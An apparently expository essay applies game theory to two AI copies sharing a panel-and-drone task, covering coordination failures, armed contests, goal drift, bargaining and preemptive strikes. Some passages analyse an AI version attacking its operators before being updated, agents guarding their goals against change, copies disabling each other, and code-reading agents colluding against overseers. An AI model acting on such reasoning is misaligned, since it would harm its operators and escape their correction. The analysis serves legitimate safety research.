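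Even when agents only need to match each other's choices, sharing a model may not be enough. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The lamp would work perfectly if both players knew what it meant, but they have no prior agreement, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall and score a certain 5. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro switched the lamp on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", because each had concluded that its own reading was the natural one.

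When Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75 per cent of cases to doing so in about 5 per cent. Otherwise it switched the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its copy no information about the animal. The models behaved as if they had a consistent private convention when they did not.

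*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that such failures will become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. The evidence is mixed. Hayler and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but that GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for teams dividing up goals on a map. All seven models finished faster on average when they settled their own clashes than when they followed a fixed tie-breaking rule, although some individual trials took longer.

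Agreeing in advance is a more reliable remedy. When Hayler and colleagues gave both players the same written principles for coordinating, the players consistently took the safe 5. Two copies of one agent could do even better if they agreed before the split on what the lamp means or which gate to choose.

### Missing messages and private information

Agents could solve the delivery problem with one message naming the north gate, but one of them has to send it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested language-model agents whose tasks required information that other agents held. The agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, and sending information carried no penalty. Some models reached about 80 per cent of the maximum while others stayed below 20 per cent, partly because agents withheld information or sent it late. Senders gained nothing for themselves by helping, so the agents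 may not have fully adopted the group's goal, in addition to coordinating poorly.

When agents can't share everything they know, the best plan depends on who knows what. *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) sets out the general problem. The result depends on uncertain facts, and each agent learns some of them before acting. The team has to choose all the agents' decision rules together, in advance, to get the best expected result, and each rule can depend only on information its agent will have.

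Suppose the raiders stay at home on a random half of days, and a radar shows each morning whether they are coming. If the radar is at the arms site, the copies need no messages. The factory copy makes 12 panels every day. The arms copy makes 4 panels on quiet days, and 2 panels and 4 drones on raid days, so the team averages 15 panels a day. If the radar is at the factory and the radio is broken, the arms copy's best rule is to make 4 drones every day, and the average falls to 14. Repairing the radio therefore adds an average of 1 panel a day, but only if the radar is at the factory.

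Arrow describes a case where several managers each hold one resource and know only their own supply. Each can use the resource separately or put it toward a joint product that needs equal amounts of every resource. If they knew one another's supplies, they would all contribute as much as the manager with the least. Since they don't, the best rule is for each to contribute everything up to a common ceiling, which the team calculates in advance from the probabilities. Some contributions are still wasted even when every manager follows this rule.

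Limited communication can recover much of this loss. In Groves and Radner's model, a resource manager announces a price and each enterprise manager replies with the quantity wanted. One exchange does as well as sending the resource manager full details of every enterprise's production. As the number of enterprises grows, the percentage lost compared with complete communication shrinks toward zero. But the proof assumes that production has a quadratic form, and a limit for very many enterprises does not show that the loss is small for a team of two.

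### Why planning for two is harder than planning for one

The original AI could write a complete plan for both copies before the split, but finding the best such plan can be extremely hard. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. In their model, the agents share one reward and act over a fixed number of steps, but each sees only its own observations. A central planner has to give each agent a rule that specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent might make.

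The number of possible rules grows very fast. An agent that makes one yes-or-no observation a day could have any of 1,024 histories by the tenth day, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for choosing between two actions on that day alone. An agent working alone can judge each action by its own history, but with two agents, the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on observations the first never sees.

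Bernstein and colleagues showed that for two or more agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which means no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). They thought an exact solution would most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The single-agent version with incomplete information is in an easier class, and a single agent that sees everything can solve its version in polynomial time.

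The proof turns a puzzle about tiling a huge grid into a planning problem. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square without knowing the other's, and they avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to the same valid tiling. They can be sure of avoiding it only if their rules for naming tiles describe a valid tiling of the entire grid, so finding a perfect joint plan is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

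The theorem is about solving the worst cases exactly. The running case belongs to the same broad family, but a few lines of arithmetic solve it. Free and instant communication would also remove the extra difficulty, because two agents that share every observation can plan as one. The theorem gives us reason to expect that copies with a poor connection will find workable plans rather than perfect ones, and so will suffer some losses that neither intended.

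### Separating goals from the ability to coordinate

When two agents do badly together, the cause may be their goals or their coordination. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give a way to measure the two separately. In a delegation game, several people each hand their decisions to an AI agent, and the agents then interact. Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are, and equals 1 only if they are identical. Collective capability, CC, measures how much of the available benefit the agents manage to obtain. If each agent responds perfectly to the others, then

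welfare achieved = w₀ + CC × (w* − w₀),

where welfare is the average payoff, w* is the best the agents could achieve together, and w₀ is the result of the worst Nash equilibrium.

At the two gates, collective alignment is always 1, because the copies want the same thing. The best result is 14 panels. In the worst equilibrium, both copies toss coins and average 8 panels, and neither can do better while the other keeps tossing. Copies that toss coins therefore have a CC of 0. Copies that choose the same gate three times in four average 11 panels and have a CC of 0.5, and copies with a working radio have a CC of 1.

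Sourbut and colleagues proved that any one of their measures can take any value while the others stay fixed, so perfect agreement about goals doesn't guarantee any level of coordination. They also proved that in some games, perfectly rational agents would all get their ideal result, but agents that each fall slightly short of their best response can end up close to their worst. In simulations of small random games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy when there are few options.

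Capability is also harder to infer from behaviour than alignment is, because agents with fixed abilities may never produce the better and worse outcomes an observer would need for comparison. An observer who only sees agents work together cannot tell how well each would do alone. Someone who saw the two copies average 11 panels a day could not tell whether that was a poor result without knowing that they could make 9 apart and 14 with a working radio.

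## Checking whether the goals are really identical

The plan that produced 14 panels a day for the two copies reduced the arms copy's own output by 1 panel a day. The arms copy accepted this because it cared only about the total. If it wanted as many panels of its own as possible, it would refuse unless the factory copy gave it more than 1 panel a day in exchange for the drones. The factory copy would give anything under 6, because the drones add 6 panels a day to its own output. Both would still gain from the trade, but they would disagree about how many panels the factory copy should give.

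An operator could easily miss this change of goal, because the instruction "make as many panels of mine as possible" would read the same at both sites.

### Two copies that each want their own panels

Suppose the raiders stop coming, so drones are useful only against the other copy. Nobody enforces ownership. At the end of each day, each copy takes a share of all the panels equal to its share of all the drones. If there are no drones, each takes half.

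Copies with a shared-outcome goal would build no drones here, because building a drone uses up panels and only changes who holds the rest. Together they would make 16 panels a day. Copies with own-results goals could not keep this peace. If neither has drones, each gets 8 panels, but either could get more by building one drone and taking all the remaining panels, which would be 13 for the factory copy or 15.5 for the arms copy.

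Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out a model that shows where this ends. Each side divides its resources between producing goods and producing weapons, and the weapons determine who gets the goods. Let F and A be the numbers of drones that the factory copy and the arms copy make per day. A drone costs the factory copy 3 panels and the arms copy half a panel, so total output is

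T = 16 − 3F − A/2.

An extra drone gives a copy a larger share of a smaller output. Each copy adds drones until the gain and the loss are equal:

factory copy: T × A/(F + A)² = 3 × F/(F + A)

arms copy: T × F/(F + A)² = ½ × A/(F + A)

The left side of each condition is the increase in the copy's share from one more drone, multiplied by the panels at stake. The right side is the number of panels the copy gives up to build that drone, multiplied by the share of them it would have kept. Dividing one condition by the other gives A² = 6F², so the arms copy builds about 2.45 times as many drones as the other copy. Substituting this back into the conditions gives the only Nash equilibrium, where fractions are daily averages.

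| | Share of day spent on drones | Drones made | Panels made | Panels taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory copy | 47% | 1.9 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Arms copy | 58% | 4.6 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

Total output falls from 16 to 8. The factory copy makes almost four-fifths of the panels and keeps less than a third of them.

The copies' timetables would show little of this, because both copies spend close to 50 per cent of their time on drones. The factory copy spent 50 per cent when working alone, and the arms copy did so when cooperating fully.

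The arms copy takes more because it gives up fewer panels for each weapon it builds. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, describes this as a comparative advantage in making guns. A better factory can help the other side more than its owner. If the factory copy's panel line doubled in speed to 24 a day, it would give up 6 panels for each drone instead of 3, so it would build slightly fewer drones. The arms copy would build more, because there would be more to take. Output would rise from 8 to 14. The factory copy's take would rise from 2.3 to 3.1, and the arms copy's from 5.7 to 10.9. Skaperdas cites work by Francisco Gonzalez on conditions in which adopting a better technology would leave a country consuming less, so the country would reject it even if it were free.

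A copy with fewer resources overall can also do surprisingly well. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders have a rational motive to fight harder, and therefore often gain ground on richer ones. Suppose one site could make 12 panels or 12 drones a day, and the other 6 of either. In equilibrium, each would build 4.5 drones and end up with 4.5 panels a day. The poorer copy would spend 75 per cent of its day on drones and the richer one 37.5 per cent.

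Both results depend on the form of the model. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's general version, the shares depend on each side's number of drones raised to a power m, which measures how much a lead in weapons matters. As long as both sides still produce some goods, output is 1/(m + 1) of what it would be without weapons. The calculation above uses m = 1, so output halves. With m = ½, it would fall by only a third, to 10.7. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one when fighting is decisive enough. Skaperdas warns that the less productive side does not always come out ahead in models with more general forms of production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates of these functions from data, so the model is better evidence that own-results goals lead to arming than of how much arming to expect.

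### Goals that are almost the same

A small difference between copies' goals can cause more than a slight loss. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example. Two AI agents each supply one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service equals that of its weaker part. Both agents care about the quality of the whole, but each also gets a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one. If the parts are equally good, each gets half the bonus.

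The best outcome for the service is for both to choose 7, which gives each agent 7 + 2 = 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. It loses 1 point of quality and gains the other half of the bonus. Its partner now gets only 6 and does better by dropping to 5. The same temptation exists at every level above zero:

| Quality both choose | Payoff to each | Payoff to one that drops a level | Payoff to its partner |
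|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | cannot drop | |

The agents can reach 0 by reasoning alone, without going through these steps in practice. An agent can work out that 7 is never its best choice, whatever its partner does. If it expects its partner to see this too, 6 is never best either, and the same reasoning rules out every level except 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would also end up at 0 if each agent learned only from its own payoff.

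The result depends on the size of the bonus relative to a single step in quality, not to the whole scale. A bonus of 4 would give the same result on a scale of 0 to 1,000 as on a scale of 0 to 7, even though the agents' interests would be almost identical on the longer scale. An agent that drops a level gains half the bonus, or 2 points, so it has no reason to drop if the levels are more than 2 points apart. If the only possible qualities were 0, 3 and 6, an agent that dropped from 6 to 3 would go from 8 points to 7, so both agents could safely stay at 6.

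Nearly identical goals do much less damage in the contest over panels. Suppose each copy values its own panels at 1 and its partner's at some weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives the own-results goal and a weight of 1 the shared-outcome goal. Solving the contest again gives these results:

| Weight on partner's panels | Factory copy's time on drones | Arms copy's time on drones | Total panels per day |
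|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 58% | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 29% | 13.1 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 5% | 15.6 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 16.0 |

At a weight of 0.9, the copies still arm, but they lose less than half a panel a day. Each extra drone increases a copy's share by less than the one before, so the copies soon stop adding them. In the service example, the reward for dropping another level never shrinks. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing both how similar the two goals are and how much an agent gains from each further step.

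Small differences are also hard to detect. A copy that gives its partner's panels a weight of 0.9 would give up one of its own panels if its partner gained two, just as a copy with a shared-outcome goal would. If its partner gained only 1.05 panels, it would refuse, while the shared-outcome copy would accept. An examiner who offered only generous trades would miss this difference.

Copies may have a way to cooperate in the service example that strangers lack. If an agent knows that its partner runs the same program and faces the same choice, it may reason that they will both choose the same quality. It then only has to compare the outcomes where both choose the same level, such as 9 points at level 7 and 8 points at level 6, and it chooses 7. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that decision theorists disagree about this reasoning. Evidential decision theory supports it because it treats an agent's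 own choice as evidence of what the other will do, while causal decision theory rejects it because neither agent's choice causes the other's. The reasoning is also harder to apply to the factory and arms copies, because they have different equipment and it isn't obvious what "the same choice" would mean for them.

### Goals that drift apart after the split

Two copies with exactly the same final goal when they split may not keep it. An agent's final goal can change over time through retraining, error or self-modification, which is called goal drift. One argument holds that goal drift turns successive versions of an AI system into enemies, because developers regularly update software and an update may change the system's goal. Suppose the old version wants as many black solar panels in the world as possible, while the new version wants blue ones. Every panel the new version makes is a lost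 opportunity for the old one. The new version probably has fewer faults and more training data, so the old version's prospects get worse the longer it waits.

On this view, weak agents may attack earlier than strong ones. Suppose an old version's chance of overpowering its operators doubles each year, while the number of equally strong rivals triples. If it must defeat all of them to achieve its goal, its overall chance of success falls by a third each year. It therefore does best to attack immediately, even if that chance is already small.

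The argument is sound if the goals are completely opposed and only one can win, but few updates would make them so. Suppose each version valued a panel of the wrong colour at nine-tenths of one in its own, and finished the panels it took in its own colour. The contest would then give the same result as a weight of 0.9, with 15.6 panels a day instead of 16. The argument also assumes that the old version can only fight or lose, although it might bargain.

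Agents may also try to prevent their goals from drifting. Bostrom argued that an agent has reason to protect its final goals. He also suggested that software agents may have little reason to preserve any particular copy of themselves, since they can duplicate themselves or move to other hardware. An old version that wanted panels would therefore accept a better successor that wanted the same panels, and would object only if the successor wanted something else.

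*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of goals perfectly, far into the future. It also argues that institutions built from such systems could then pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years. If this is right, drift in the copies' goals over 100 days would be an avoidable failure of maintenance.

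Simple backups can help keep the copies' goals identical. Suppose the original agent stores its goal in three separate files before the split, and each file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption over a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more files fail is about 3 in a million, so a majority vote would nearly always recover the original. The copies could also compare their current goals with the stored version.

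But this works only if the copies can read the goal separately from the rest of the system. In a trained neural network, whatever serves as a goal may be spread through the same numbers that store everything else the network has learned. If both copies keep learning, those numbers will differ even if their goals do not. Two copies can also keep the same written goal but come to interpret it differently. If someone invents a solar coating for walls, the factory copy may count a coated wall as a panel while the arms copy does not. They could ask an untouched copy saved from the day of the split to decide, but the question may never have come up before, so its answer might be no better than theirs.

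Bostrom also listed reasons an agent might deliberately change its own goals, and some apply differently to the two copies. An agent has reason to discard part of a goal if that part takes a lot of storage or computation and is unlikely to affect any decision. The factory copy might drop a clause about how to use weapons, and the arms copy might drop one about factory safety. An agent can also have reason to change its goals because of what other people want them to be, and the two sites may have managers who want different things. In these cases, the difference in resources produces a difference in goals. A copy that has not drifted may also be unable to tell whether its partner has, which can cause further problems.

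### Why rivals would still prefer a deal

Different goals do not by themselves explain why two copies would fight. In the contest, the factory copy ends up with 2.3 panels a day and the arms copy with 5.7. Both would be better off if they built no drones and split the day's 16 panels, with 10 going to the factory copy and 6 to the arms copy. The same is true of any split that gives the arms copy between 5.7 and 13.7 panels. If each copy just kept what it made, the arms copy would get only 4, so the factory copy would have to give it at least 1.7 more a day to make peace worthwhile.

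In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions, rational states have some settlement that they would all prefer to a risky and costly fight. Powell (2006) gives a short version of the arithmetic in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Suppose one side would win everything with probability p, and fighting would destroy a fraction d of what is at stake. By fighting, the two sides can expect to get p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), which add up to 1 − d. If they settle, they divide the whole amount, so each can take what it expected from fighting, and they still have d left to share. To explain a war, we therefore need to know why the sides failed to agree, as well as what they wanted. Powell lists Fearon's three possible reasons as private information, an inability to commit, and stakes that the sides cannot divide.

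On the day of the split, each copy knows what the other can do, so private information can arise only later. Suppose a fire breaks out at the arms copy's drone plant, and the factory copy doesn't know whether the plant can still make 8 drones a day or only 2. In a contest, the arms copy would get 5.7 panels if the plant is intact and 4.4 if it is damaged. If the factory copy offers 6 panels, the arms copy will accept in either case and the factory copy will keep 10. If it offers 4.5, the arms copy will accept if the plant is damaged, leaving the factory copy with 11.5, but will refuse if the plant is intact, leaving it with 2.3. If the plant's capacity becomes clear once the contest begins, the low offer is better on average when the chance that the plant is intact is below about 16 per cent, and the factory copy will then knowingly risk a contest.

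The arms copy could report the damage, but it would then get 4.5 panels instead of 6. So it has a reason to deny the damage, and the factory copy has a reason to ignore the denial. Letting the factory copy inspect the plant would solve the problem.

Powell thinks theorists have relied too heavily on this explanation. It fits long wars badly, because after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength well. Better information can also sometimes make war more likely. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted.

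**Inability to commit.** Even if both copies know everything, they may be unable to rely on each other's promises. Suppose they agree on the division of 10 and 6. Each then either keeps the agreement by making no drones or breaks it by making as many as in the contest. The table gives the factory copy's panels first.

| | Arms copy keeps the agreement | Arms copy breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory copy keeps the agreement | 10, 6 | 0, 13.7 |
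| Factory copy breaks it | 10.3, 0 | 2.3, 5.7 |

Each copy gets more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, so both break it and end up with 2.3 and 5.7. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which individually rational choices leave both players worse off.

Repeating the game can help the copies keep their agreement. Suppose each copy keeps it until the other breaks it, and builds drones every day after that. By breaking the agreement, the arms copy gains 7.7 panels on the first day but loses only 0.3 a day afterwards. With no fixed end date, it will keep the agreement only if it values each day's panels at 96 per cent or more of the previous day's. If the copies divided the panels equally, 71 per cent would be enough. An agreement is therefore harder to sustain when it leaves the stronger side barely better off than fighting.

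But the running case ends on day 100. On the last day the copies have no future cooperation to protect, so both will build drones. Both know this on day 99, so neither gains by holding back that day, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to day 1. A deadline that both copies know can therefore undermine an agreement that would survive without one.

Caring about the future can also make war more attractive if a victory is permanent. In a two-period example from Skaperdas, two countries produce 100 units of goods in each period and each spends 20 on weapons. If they settle, each gets 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, the war destroys 20 units and each expects a payoff of 20, but the winner gets all 100 in the second period and no longer needs weapons. Each has an even chance of winning. If δ is the value of a unit in the second period compared with one in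 the first, both prefer war when

20 + 50δ > 30 + 30δ, which means δ > ½.

Long horizons favour peace when the victim of a broken promise survives to retaliate, but they can favour war when the first fight permanently decides the outcome. Whether two AI copies fight therefore depends a lot on whether one could permanently shut down the other or take over its site.

Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power can also lead to war. A side about to become weaker cannot trust its rival to stay generous afterward, so it may attack while it still has the advantage. In the running case, rebuilding the factory copy's workshop to make 8 drones a day would reduce what the arms copy could win in a contest from 5.7 panels to 5.1. Peace saves 8 panels a day, so the factory copy could easily compensate its rival in advance for the loss of 0.6. A rebuild that left the arms copy almost powerless would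 be much more dangerous.

The copies could easily share panels, but there might be only one control room, which they could not divide. They could toss a weighted coin that gave each the same chance of winning as a fight would, and avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Powell concludes that such disputes are really commitment problems.

### Whether AI systems could make better bargains

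Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies this theory to advanced AI systems. It is part of a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* Clifton sees some grounds for optimism, because AI systems may be able to prove things about themselves that people and states cannot. An agent could let its rival inspect a copy of it until the rival understood its commitments. If a full inspection would expose a weakness, the agents could have their copies inspect each other and report only what was needed for a bargain. Two agents could also build a successor together whose goal was to carry out their treaty, which is known as a value handshake. Bostrom similarly suggested that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change.

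Copies of one system can use an even simpler method. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe programs that can read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else. The factory and arms copies could use this rule on the day of the split even if each wanted only its own panels. But the programs have to match exactly, so a harmless bug fix at one site would end cooperation. A more robust program cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. Two copies of this program always cooperate, and it doesn't need its opponent to have the same code.

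Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might still fight. A system that stopped to make itself easier to inspect might fall behind a rival that did not. AGIs might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. And some systems might be so complex that others could learn how willing they were to fight only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. This last problem is smaller for copies of one system, since each starts with detailed knowledge of the other's design. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that bargaining between AIs and humans is especially likely to fail, partly because AI abilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly. Two copies would have less trouble measuring each other's abilities at first, but a sudden increase in one copy's abilities could upset their agreements too.

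Better ways of making commitments can also create new dangers. Suppose the arms copy irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets at least 9 panels, and the factory copy does the same for 10. The demands total 19 panels, but there are only 16. Each copy may have made a reasonable guess about what the other would accept, but they now have to fight. Clifton points out that no amount of credibility solves this problem, because each agent has to commit without knowing what the other will do. They could reduce the risk by agreeing on a fallback procedure for incompatible demands. Small improvements in credibility could even make things worse, by encouraging agents to make and carry out more threats.

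All of this assumes that both sides lose something they value by fighting. Clifton considers exceptions, such as an agent that wants its rival to do badly, and thinks such extreme cases unlikely. But training could push agents in that direction. If developers select whichever agent does best relative to the others, an agent can improve its chances by harming its rivals, even if it also harms itself somewhat. Suppose the operators ranked the two sites every month and kept only the copy with more panels. Each copy might come to want a lead over the other rather than panels as such. No agreement could then make both better off, because any gain in one copy's lead would be an equal loss for the other.

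## How agents that want the same outcome can still fight

The two copies could fight even if both still have the shared-outcome goal, because each acts on its beliefs about the other and cannot observe the other's goal directly.

Two agents that want exactly the same house built might still fight if they know little about what goes on inside each other, a reader suggested in the comments on Harris and Suo's post about two-agent POWER. Each agent might reason that if it were gone, the house might not turn out right. It would then gather resources to protect itself, and the two might end up fighting over those resources. In Harris and Suo's experiments, agents with identical rewards valued every position identically. The reply to the reader was that the model reveals little about imperfect information. Because of the order in which its agents learn, neither has to guess what the other wants.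 The identical valuations are therefore not evidence against the reader's worry.

### When it pays to strike first

The copies in the running case make 14 panels a day together. Alone, the factory copy makes 6 and the arms copy makes 3. Suppose each copy knows that its own goal is intact but thinks there is a probability q that its partner's goal has drifted. A drifted partner will wreck everything and cut output to 0 unless it is disabled. Whichever copy acts first can disable the other without using or losing any of its own resources, and then carries on alone.

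A copy that trusts its partner can expect 14 × (1 − q) panels a day. A copy that strikes gets its solo output S for certain. Striking is better when

S > 14 × (1 − q), which means q > 1 − S/14.

| | Panels per day alone | Strikes if the chance of drift is above |
|---|---|---|
| Factory copy | 6 | 4/7, or 57% |
| Arms copy | 3 | 11/14, or 79% |
| Factory copy with a rebuilt drone workshop | 9 | 5/14, or 36% |

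The copy that needs its partner less is quicker to attack. Here that is the factory copy, even though its partner has the weapons plant.

The last row supports the worry about agents that gather resources for their own protection. Rebuilding the workshop doesn't increase what the copies make together, but a cautious factory copy might do it as insurance against losing its partner. Its threshold for striking would then fall from 57 per cent to 36 per cent, so it would strike at a 40 per cent suspicion that it would previously have tolerated.

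These thresholds depend heavily on how much damage a drifted partner does and how well a strike works, so distrust is most dangerous when a copy believes that waiting could be disastrous and that striking is easy. If a drifted arms copy merely stopped sending drones, the factory copy could go back to guarding itself and still make 6 panels a day, so it would have no reason to strike at any level of suspicion. If a strike succeeded only half the time and a failed one left nothing, striking would be worth 3 panels to the factory copy, and its threshold would rise to 79 per cent.

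### Fear of a loyal partner

The factory copy also has to consider that a loyal partner might strike out of fear. If a loyal arms copy disabled the factory, it would go on making 3 panels a day, and the factory copy values those as much as its own. Suppose the factory copy puts the chance of drift at 40 per cent. If it is sure that a loyal partner would never strike, it expects 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 panels from trusting and 6 from striking, so it trusts. If it thinks a loyal partner would strike with a chance of 40 per cent, it expects

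0.6 × (0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 3) = 5.76

panels from trusting, so it strikes. This can happen even if both copies are loyal and both would prefer to make 14 panels together.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether rational players could frighten each other into attacking. In the book version, Schelling (1980) began with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling pointed out that business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the joint assets have the same problem.

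In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attacks 0. Each player also has a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or a mistake, and both players know both chances. Each player's fear doesn't increase the other's, although it seems that it should. If both chances are below 50 per cent, both players choose peace, and the only attacks are the irrational or mistaken ones. If either chance is above 50 per cent, both players attack.

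The two copies are in a similar position if each knows that the other puts the chance of drift at 40 per cent. Suppose the arms copy were certain that the factory copy, if loyal, was about to strike. By waiting, the arms copy could still expect 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 panels a day, because a loyal factory copy would keep making panels after disabling it. By striking, it would get only 3, so a loyal arms copy would wait. The factory copy can work this out, so it has no reason to fear a loyal partner, and it trusts the arms copy after all.

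The factory copy's fear is reasonable only if it doesn't know how suspicious its partner is. A loyal arms copy that was certain of an attack would strike if it thought the chance of drift was above 50 per cent. If it expected no attack from a loyal partner, it would strike only if it thought that chance was above 79 per cent. The factory copy may not know whether something at the other site has made its partner that suspicious.

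### When suspicion is private

Small risks can spread much further when neither side knows the other's motives. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes two players who each choose whether to be aggressive. Aggression lowers a player's payoff by c, which only that player knows. An aggressive player gains μ if the other is peaceful, and a peaceful player loses d if the other is aggressive.

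Suppose μ is 1, d is 11, and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Players with c below 1 are always aggressive, and they make up 10 per cent of the population. A player with c above 1 therefore expects to lose at least 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 if it stays peaceful, and to get 0.9 × 1 − c if it is aggressive and only that 10 per cent are aggressive. Aggression is better for it if c is below 2, so 20 per cent of players are now aggressive. That makes aggression better for everyone with c below 3, then 4, and so on until all the players are aggressive, although 90 per cent of them would have preferred to be peaceful towards a peaceful opponent.

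If d were 6 instead of 11, players with c above 6 would stay peaceful whatever they expected, and aggression would stop spreading at 20 per cent of players.

A shared goal gives the copies some protection of this kind. A loyal arms copy that puts the chance of drift below 50 per cent will not strike, however likely it thinks an attack is, because panels that a loyal factory copy makes without it still count towards its goal. Baliga and Sjöström's players lack this protection because each cares only about its own payoff. The factory copy has less protection. If it were certain that a loyal arms copy would strike, it would strike first even with no suspicion of drift, because 6 panels are better than 3.

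Exchanging messages before acting can help prevent a fight, even if the messages are free and unenforceable. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models this kind of exchange. The messages can be informative even though every player wants its opponent to stay peaceful, because players of intermediate toughness mostly want to know what the other will do, so that they can do the same. They can send a hawkish message, which provokes some opponents but leaves no doubt about what each side will do. Once these players have identified themselves, most of those who send peaceful messages can trust one another. If players who always prefer to arm are rare enough, the chance of an arms race can fall from certainty to almost zero.

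A 40 per cent chance of drift is high enough that reassurance alone would probably not help the two copies much. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk cannot solve the problem if the cause is false alarms rather than uncertainty about motives.

Schelling's second model is about false alarms. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. With a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A player that thinks an attack has become more likely will accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. That player is then more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other player reason to adjust its own system in the same way. Depending on the numbers, the adjustments may settle down or get out of control.

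Schelling also found that a player can gain by visibly giving up its ability to launch a surprise attack. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their joint vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. The arms copy could put a lock on its drones that opens only with codes from both sites. Then the factory copy would no longer fear a loyal partner, and the value of trusting would rise from 5.76 panels back to 8.4.

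### Inspecting the other copy

The most direct remedy for distrust is to find out whether the partner has drifted. If the factory copy could do this perfectly when the chance of drift is 40 per cent, it would cooperate with a loyal partner and disable a drifted one. It would then expect

0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 6 = 10.8

panels a day, 2.4 more than it expects from trusting blindly.

An imperfect inspection is still useful, but it can cause fights. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of drifted partners and 10 per cent of loyal ones. If the factory copy strikes whenever its partner is flagged, it expects about 10.1 panels a day, but it disables a loyal partner in 6 cases out of 100. A more sensitive inspection that flagged 99 per cent of drifted partners and 30 per cent of loyal ones would raise that to 18 cases out of 100 and lower the expected number of panels to 9.3 a day.

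A copy may not need to know its partner's goal if it can predict what the partner will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's code before a Prisoner's Dilemma. One program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Earlier work by Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot find these proofs and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each can cooperate only after proving that the other will. DupocBot can also cooperate with programs that aren't identical to it, and no opponent can exploit it.

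Full access to another program is rare in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues also model partial transparency. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. Transparency is full when the distribution assigns all its probability to the actual opponent. If the distribution is the same whatever the opponent is, the players learn nothing about each other and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In the experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and it also led to more cooperation in a simulation where the more successful programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues treat this partly as a danger, because AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work could use the same knowledge to collude against their overseers.

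Even short code is difficult to read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models have since become good at this analysis, and the best ones in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) scored above 85 per cent on a test of it.

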